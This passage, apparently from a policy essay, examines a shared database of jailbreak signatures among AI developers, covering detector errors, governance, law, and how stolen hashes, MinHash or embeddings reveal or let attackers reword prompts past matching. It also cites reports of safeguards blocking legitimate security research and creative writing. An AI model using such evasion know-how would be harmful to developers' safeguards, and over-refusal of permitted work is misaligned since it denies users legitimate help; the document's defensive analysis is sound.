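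Even additions made in good faith can make a detector worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious examples with jailbreaks from one family. On Llama 3, the detector went from catching almost none of that family to catching all of it, and its average detection rate on eleven other families fell only from 79% to 73%. On a Mistral model, the same change slightly reduced detection of that family, and the average on the others fell from 47% to under 10%. Adding an accurate example to a shared database therefore won't necessarily improve every member's detector.

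### Harmless users who look like attackers

Wrong blocks disproportionately affect people who work with jailbreaks or write about the same subjects, because they send prompts that resemble the entries far more often than most users do.

Safety researchers are an extreme case, because testing a model's defences often means sending it thousands of known jailbreaks, and a perfect signature would match every one. People who quote a jailbreak to discuss it would have the same problem. Suppose a teacher pastes a stored 300-word jailbreak into a chatbot and adds a 40-word question about why it works. Measured on three-word sequences, the message has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.88 to the stored entry. The earlier example of an attacker who replaced only the payload scored slightly lower, at 0.87, so the teacher's message would be the closer match under a fuzzy hash.

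Safeguards already interrupt security staff doing ordinary defensive work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any special terms on data retention.

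KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy explicitly permits security research on one's own systems and that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight Chinese model. One blog post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but others report similar trouble. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that models give even verified professionals a full answer one day and refuse the same request the next. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that restrictions on models also hamper teams responding to attacks.

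Novelists may need a villain's plan or a scene in which someone breaks the law, which is why many early jailbreaks used fictional scenarios. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that Google's chatbot began blocking creative writing and a question about converting a document's format after an update in August. These are users' reports on a site devoted to AI's faults, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

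All these complaints concern individual companies' safeguards, not shared signatures, but they show which users would be most at risk if several companies adopted the same overly broad entry.

### Checking entries before and after release

Independent confirmation would stop many of these errors. A second company could run a submitted prompt on its own model, or on a test copy of the affected one, and check whether it produces dangerous help. Confirmation would not stop all of them, since Meta's bank required two reviewers to agree and Newsome and colleagues used only real attacks. Sharov was therefore too optimistic in saying of the antivirus experiments that a company that analyses each file itself "will never be fooled like this". Confirmation also takes skilled staff, and the second company needs the text of the jailbreak, so a pool that distributes only fingerprints would have to make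 an exception for reviewers.

Testing an entry on harmless traffic shows whether it is too broad. According to Securelist, Kaspersky runs new detections against two collections of files before release, and checks each detection on a customer's computer against a list of known clean files. An AI company could keep a similar list of harmless prompts that no entry may block.

Testing an entry takes a lot of traffic if the pool is large. If none of n randomly chosen harmless prompts matches an entry, the entry's true false positive rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. As calculated earlier, each entry in a pool of 10,000 needs a rate of around one in a million to keep total false positives at 1%. Demonstrating that for one entry takes about three million harmless prompts without a match. Company B receives that many in about 43 minutes, but a small member might need weeks.

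The prompts should also come from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts, but it flagged 12% to 27% of real conversations, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to around 5%, but the detector then caught only 55% to 74% of jailbreaks on average. Competitors are unlikely to share users' conversations, so each member would have to run this test itself.

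Even a large test can miss harm to a small group. If security staff send one prompt in a thousand, an entry could wrongly block one in a thousand of their prompts and still meet the one-in-a-million target overall. The pool would need separate test sets for the groups whose prompts are most likely to resemble attacks. It would also have to publish the number of false positives alongside the number of attacks caught. A product can easily achieve a high malware score if it tolerates false alarms, as the testing institute AV-Comparatives notes in *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025).

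During a trial period, members would record an entry's matches without blocking anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with an entire safeguard system. For a month, the company ran new classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At company B, 0.05% would still be 50,000 prompts a day. At least 40,000 of them would be harmless, because only 10,000 of the day's prompts are jailbreaks.

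An attack keeps working while its entry is on trial. If jailbreaks spread as fast as estimated earlier, about a quarter of the repeat attacks would arrive during a one-week trial and almost three-quarters during a month-long one. A pool could shorten the trial for the most severe entries and accept more mistakes as a result.

Members could also send matching prompts to a slower check instead of blocking them outright. Anthropic's system similarly uses a first stage that takes little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. A second check limits the damage from a wrong entry, but it may miss the jailbreak that a correct entry describes, especially if the jailbreak was shared because it got past such classifiers.

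Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains that the company typically has a set period for removing content from a bank, which varies by policy. A jailbreak pool could drop each entry after a period such as 90 days unless a member confirmed that people were still using the jailbreak. But the most widespread jailbreak families in the 2023 data lasted 208 days on average. If their entries weren't renewed, members would lose protection against jailbreaks still in circulation, and an attacker could save an old one to use after its entry expired.

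After the cartoon case, Meta said it expected more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can review it again. Meta also moves harmless images to "ignore" banks to prevent further mistakes. For some banks, it identifies content with many appeals within 48 hours. A circuit breaker in a jailbreak pool would have to combine reports from all members, and attackers might try to trigger it by contesting correct blocks. The Board had recommended that Meta publish error rates for its banks, but Meta declined, saying the figures could confuse people without enough context.

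A record of who added each entry, and who checked it independently, would make the other remedies work better. If one contributor's entries turned out to be false, the pool could suspend all of them at once. Members could also see whether three companies had each found a jailbreak or two had copied the third. Antivirus companies could not tell this from VirusTotal's list of verdicts. But contributors would have to identify themselves to someone, which may discourage companies that don't want rivals to know what attacks they have seen.

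Members also need to know which of their defences used an entry. They can delete a bad hash within minutes, but a classifier trained on a bad example will keep whatever it learned until the developer retrains and retests it.

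## Who controls the pool and what it reveals

A shared database needs someone with the authority to remove bad entries and enough access to recognize them. GIFCT, the technology companies' counter-terrorism forum, has spent nearly a decade working out who should have both for its hash database, and its decisions still draw criticism.

### How GIFCT runs its database

Any member company that has signed GIFCT's information-sharing agreement can add hashes, and so can GIFCT's staff. Each entry has to fit published inclusion rules, which originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT (2021) explained that the founding companies had chosen this scope because they could agree on it. As a result, the database left out three attackers' manifestos widely recognised as terrorist propaganda.

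In 2019 GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers. Its later rules, described in GIFCT (2022), allow branded terrorist publications and manifestos chosen with the help of outside experts. By the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes had a behaviour label, and three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts. Deciding whether something glorifies terrorism takes far more judgement than checking whether a group is on a UN list.

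Outsiders can read the rules and see how many entries each label has, but they can't inspect the entries. Members can comment on each other's entries. GIFCT reports that about 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2025, and nearly all of it agreed with the entry. Members also remove their own entries, sometimes because they have deleted the original file under their privacy rules and can no longer check the entry.

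The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021. GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) lists the steps that followed, including a human rights policy. In 2022, GIFCT's staff also finished taking over management of the database, which was created when GIFCT was a consortium of companies. The assessment had also recommended a broader board. Discord and Twitch won elected seats for 2026, but Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold three of the five seats, and the board provides GIFCT's operating budget.

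START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, later reviewed the database. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that START recommended changes to make it more transparent and accurate, and that GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025. Compass, a new portal for members, came partly from the working group behind that review (Gilmour, 2026, *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*). The portal helps members, but the public still depends on GIFCT's own account of the entries' quality.

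### The "content cartel" objection

*The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, is the best-known criticism of this arrangement. Douek uses "content cartels" to mean platforms that remove content together without adequate oversight, and argues that joint decisions are harder to challenge than one company's because users can't tell who made them. Cooperation also makes a decision look more legitimate than it may be. After the Christchurch attack, for example, GIFCT's members announced they had added over 800 hashes, but nobody outside could check whether some of these came from news reports.

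Douek also warns that large companies end up setting the rules for small ones, and that when several platforms apply one decision, they can appear to have reached it independently. Even a well-defined list can do unexpected damage. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed an album cover by the rock band Scorpions as child abuse imagery. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

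GIFCT replies that members decide for themselves how to use the hashes. Douek answers that small companies rarely have time to check each match, so they will tend to accept what the large companies have listed.

The feedback figures don't show whether the entries are correct. Members might have commented little because they had checked most entries and found them correct, or because they had simply accepted them. GIFCT could test the entries' accuracy by asking several members to independently review the same random sample of a few hundred.

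Douek accepts that sharing can also protect speech. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one person in Poland, had become popular with Islamic State supporters. Its owner could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT offered a less drastic option. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarizes a discussion in which one participant thought that not using hash databases probably carries a larger human rights risk than using them.

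### Who defines a dangerous answer

AI developers would have the same difficulty agreeing on what to list. They could probably all agree to block instructions for making a nerve agent. But in the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single cybersecurity technique. A narrow scope would avoid many such arguments, though GIFCT's history suggests members would come under pressure to widen it.

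An international pool would need especially clear limits on what it accepts. Chinese law requires chatbots to avoid political content that American companies allow, so a Chinese member might regard a prompt that gets around this censorship as a jailbreak. If the pool accepted any prompt that defeats a safeguard, that member could submit it. Rules based on a short list of physical and cyber harms would exclude it.

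### Telling users why, and letting them appeal

Suppose company B blocks the teacher who pasted a stored jailbreak to ask how it works. To appeal, the teacher needs to know that a shared entry caused the block and to reach someone who can change it. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals from users, but reversing one member's decision doesn't correct the pool. Even within one company, an entry can remain after hundreds of successful appeals, as happened in Meta's cartoon case.

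The US child protection centre NCMEC already links each entry number in its hash-sharing service to the member that submitted the entry. If a jailbreak pool did the same, company B could send the teacher's successful appeal to the host, which would ask company A to narrow or withdraw the entry and warn the other members. Company A or the host would have to keep the original prompt, because without it nobody could tell whether the entry was wrong.

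A detailed explanation would also help attackers by telling them which words to change. B could instead say only that the prompt matched a shared entry and offer human review. The teacher might want more, but this is much better than an unexplained refusal. People whose prompts B logs or passes to a stricter classifier, without refusing them, might never learn that there was anything to appeal.

### Which companies can join

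GIFCT admits companies that meet six conditions, including a public ban on terrorist activity, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. Its staff help applicants meet them, and three companies published their first transparency report with that help in 2025. An AI pool could also require members to publish their false positive rates and accept appeals. But such conditions bind only companies that want to belong, and X, a founding member of GIFCT, left in 2025.

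GIFCT's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have already accepted such conditions for another shared database.

Small developers would have the most to gain because they see few attacks, but they also have the fewest people to check entries. A jailbreak pool could let them start with a short list of entries that two larger companies had confirmed. GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees in 2025, and if a jailbreak pool also charged fees, it could base them on each member's revenue.

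Developers of open-weight models are harder to include usefully. They could train a model on the pool's examples before releasing it, but they can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Users can run those copies without any filter or retrain them to remove refusals. Cloud companies that run open models for customers could still check prompts against the pool, but it has no effect on people who run the models themselves. The pool can therefore only block help that attackers can't already get from open models, which is a good reason to concentrate on jailbreaks of the most capable hosted models.

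Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models and also run hosted services. If the pool excluded them, an attacker blocked by an American chatbot could try the same template on a Chinese one. But admitting them to a full example library would give foreign rivals prompts that worked on American companies' models, possibly before those companies had fixed the weaknesses. The pool could instead send outsiders each prompt only after the affected members had blocked it. Late prompts could still help, because some developers, as DeepSeek's case suggests, are still vulnerable to old jailbreaks.

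### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to share attack prompts is fairly easy to defend under the act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans.

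A pool would face greater antitrust risk if its members agreed that all of them must refuse certain requests, because they would then be jointly limiting what customers can buy. Letting each company ignore an entry is therefore a legal precaution as well as a reply to Douek. TechFreedom's *The First Amendment's Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces nine essays that differ on how antitrust law should treat joint decisions about content, so companies can't assume the question is settled.

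Excluding a rival could also create antitrust risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that a buying cooperative does not automatically violate antitrust law by expelling a member, unless it has market power or exclusive access to something companies need to compete. An excluded developer would have a stronger case if customers or regulators expected protection that only the pool could supply. Publishing admission rules and applying them equally would reduce this risk.

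Companies have become more nervous about any cooperation since September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

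AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's reaction under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already allow agreements to slow down.

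A jailbreak pool doesn't need that exemption, because it can work without any company delaying a product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies would be wise to keep the pool's staff and meetings separate from any talks about the pace of development, so that a lawsuit over one doesn't disrupt the other.

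### Are jailbreaks cyber threats in law?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" if they follow the Act's rules. It also lets them exchange indicators with rivals for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

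The protection has become unreliable. The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months, then early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything shared after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the Act again.

It is also doubtful that the Act covers most jailbreaks. An indicator can describe a way of defeating a security control, but under the Act that control must protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon doesn't steal the chatbot's data, alter its files or shut it down. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a user's passwords fits the definition much better, and one that produces code for attacking somebody else's computers falls in between. The most dangerous biological and chemical entries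 may therefore have the weakest protection.

The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, but plaintiffs could cite database entries in negligence suits. Congress could amend the definition to include jailbreaks by name. Until it does, members have to rely on contracts with each other, which can't prevent outsiders from suing.

### Sharing users' prompts

A jailbreak prompt may contain the user's name, employer or health problems. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose the contents of those messages. One exception allows disclosure to protect the company's own rights and property. Whether the statute covers chatbots is open to argument, but if it does, this exception fits a developer's own investigation better than a warning meant to protect another developer.

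The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to any information that someone could reasonably link to a person. It treats network security as a legitimate reason to process such data when strictly necessary, but describes it in nearly the same terms as the American Act, so chemical and biological jailbreaks again fit the description badly. A company could instead argue that preventing serious crime is a legitimate interest. It would have to weigh that interest against the user's interests and show that it shared no more data than it needed to.

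Members could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing only the template, which company A may already have separated from the payload to test the template. The pool would then receive the harbour story without the user's request. Warnings about accounts are much more sensitive, because their purpose is to identify someone. GIFCT is moving towards sharing signals other than hashes, and Gilmour reports that members want safeguards and advice from human rights specialists as it does.

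### What a thief could learn

A stolen example library would give attackers working jailbreaks, sorted by model and perhaps by severity. Any company that had received an entry but not yet acted on it would be exposed, as would open-weight models that nobody can update. Distributing hashes instead of examples reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. GIFCT wrote in *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) that its hashes "cannot be easily reverse engineered". Its latest report drops "easily", although the earlier wording was more accurate.

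A thief can't reverse an exact hash but can hash guesses until one matches. If the thief knows all but four words of the 16-word sentence from the harbour story and has 2,000 candidates for each missing word, there are 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible versions. A fast graphics processor, computing roughly 10 billion hashes a second, could try them all in about 27 minutes. With no words known and a vocabulary of 20,000, there are about 10⁶⁸ versions, far too many to try.

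Fuzzy hashes are weaker because a thief can guess the text one piece at a time. A 20,000-word vocabulary allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and trying each with all 100 of MinHash's hash functions would take about 22 hours at the same speed. The harbour sentence has only 14 sequences, so each supplies an average of about seven of the 100 stored numbers. Nearly every correct guess would match at least two of those numbers, and a wrong guess almost never would. The thief could then rebuild the sentence from overlapping sequences, such as "at the harbour" and "the harbour school". From a 300-word template, the thief would recover only fragments.

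Embeddings tolerate even more rewording and can also reveal text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The model repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, though it did much worse on longer passages. Even an inexact reconstruction would often reveal the subject.

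| Signature | Changes it tolerates | What a thief can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Capitals and spacing | Whether a guessed text is on the list |
| MinHash | A few changed words | Most of a short text, fragments of a long one |
| Written rule | Any change that keeps the key words | Which words to avoid |
| Embedding | Paraphrase | The subject, and sometimes the exact words |
| Full example | Whatever a classifier can learn from it | The whole jailbreak |

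A signature that can match a reworded prompt has to keep some of what the two versions share, so someone who steals the signature can use it to check whether their guesses are getting closer to the original prompt.

BinaryShield's random bit flips hide some of this information, but they also make matching less accurate. Suppose the system flips each of the 768 stored bits with probability q, and an incoming prompt would otherwise have differed on d bits. The expected difference becomes

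d′ = 768q + (1 − 2q)d

With q = 0.1, a paraphrase that differed from the stored prompt on 150 bits differs on about 197, while an unrelated prompt still differs on 384, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth. More noise would protect the stored prompt better but make the paraphrase harder to recognise.

Without recovering any text from a stolen list, attackers can also check whether their own jailbreak is on it and, if so, reword it privately until it no longer matches. The Global Network Initiative's suggested safeguards include preventing bulk downloads, which would require members to query a central server instead of keeping their own copies.

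### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In a common version, companies A and B first agree on a way to turn each fingerprint into a number h. Then:

1. A chooses a secret number a, computes hᵃ for every entry in its list and sends B the results in random order.
2. B chooses a secret number b, computes hᵇ for each incoming prompt and sends that to A.
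3. A raises each of B's numbers to the power a and returns them in the same order.
4. B raises each of the numbers from A's list to the power b and looks for matches.

A match means that the original fingerprints were the same, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

In a toy example, both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The harbour story's number is 3, and the secrets are a = 5 and b = 7. A's list contains 13, the remainder of 3⁵. When the story reaches B, B sends 2, the remainder of 3⁷. A raises 2 to the fifth power and returns 9. B raises the 13 from A's list to the seventh power and also gets 9, so the prompt matches. A harmless prompt with the number 4 comes back as 16 and matches nothing. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can work out the other's secret.

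B learns which of its prompts match but can't read the other entries. A can see how many prompts B checked, but not their contents. Google has used a related method since 2019 to warn people that their passwords have appeared in stolen data.

The computing load is manageable. For 100 million prompts a day, steps 2 and 3 take 200 million calculations. At a tenth of a millisecond each, that is under six hours of work for one processor core, plus about 6 gigabytes of traffic. But B has to wait for A's reply before it can clear a prompt, and it has to decide what to do if A's server is down. With several contributors, B would need either a separate exchange with each or one host that held everyone's entries.

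Guessing also becomes much slower, since every guess has to go through A. If A limits B to 100 million queries a day, trying the 16 trillion versions of the harbour sentence would take over 400 years instead of 27 minutes.

The basic method finds only exact matches, however. Members could run it on MinHash bands, which turn fuzzy matching into a series of exact comparisons. With 20 bands, the work and traffic would be 20 times greater, and a guesser could again learn from a match on one band that the text was close. Other methods compare embeddings privately, but they take far more computation.

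Private matching also makes appeals harder. If B can't read the entry, it can't explain a block to the teacher or judge whether the block was fair, so someone other than the contributor still needs access to the text.

### Three possible hosts

That access makes the choice of host important, because the host would hold the most dangerous material and settle disputes about it.

| | Industry body | Independent clearinghouse | Government agency |
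|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Frontier Model Forum | CERT/CC | CAISI |
| Main advantage | Members already exchange jailbreaks | It has no AI product to protect | It has legal authority and access to intelligence |
| Main weakness | Rivals set the rules and decide who joins | Companies can withhold money and data | Political pressure, and less trust abroad |
| Who could hear appeals | The members | Reviewers outside the companies | Officials, then the courts |

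An industry body could start soonest, since the Forum has a signed agreement and its member companies have experienced staff. But its members would also be judging complaints about their own entries. GIFCT began similarly and took years to add elected board seats. Running such a service need not be expensive. GIFCT spent about $216,000 of its 2025 programme budget on incident response and the database together, compared with $1.2 million on supporting members. Members would also have the cost of connecting their own systems.

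A clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could overrule a contributor and admit companies that the Forum's members would rather exclude. But it would still rely on the companies for jailbreaks and money.

A government agency could use classified knowledge of weapons to test entries, and Congress could give it power to require reports. But a government that runs a list of prompts to block may be tempted to add political ones. Douek quotes a technology executive who expected governments to "all come knocking" once they heard of a central terrorism database. Government involvement can also make a search subject to constitutional limits, as in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), where a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as a government entity or agent when it opened a user's email.

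Congress is considering three bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a regulator could audit a pool without running it. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who might also be able to check a sample of entries.

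Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning another industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

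*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a new body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The plans don't include a jailbreak database, but the body could set the rules for what goes into a shared pool and how quickly members must respond to an entry, while someone else held the prompts.

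Membership is still unsettled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. The body's founders would be writing safety rules for a market they lead, and 李 reports that some people fear it will become a barrier to competitors.

The companies' planned AI body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court. The AI body would have no such supervisor, because a draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration. If the body set the rules for a jailbreak pool, an excluded developer or a wrongly blocked user would have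 no higher authority to appeal to without filing a lawsuit.
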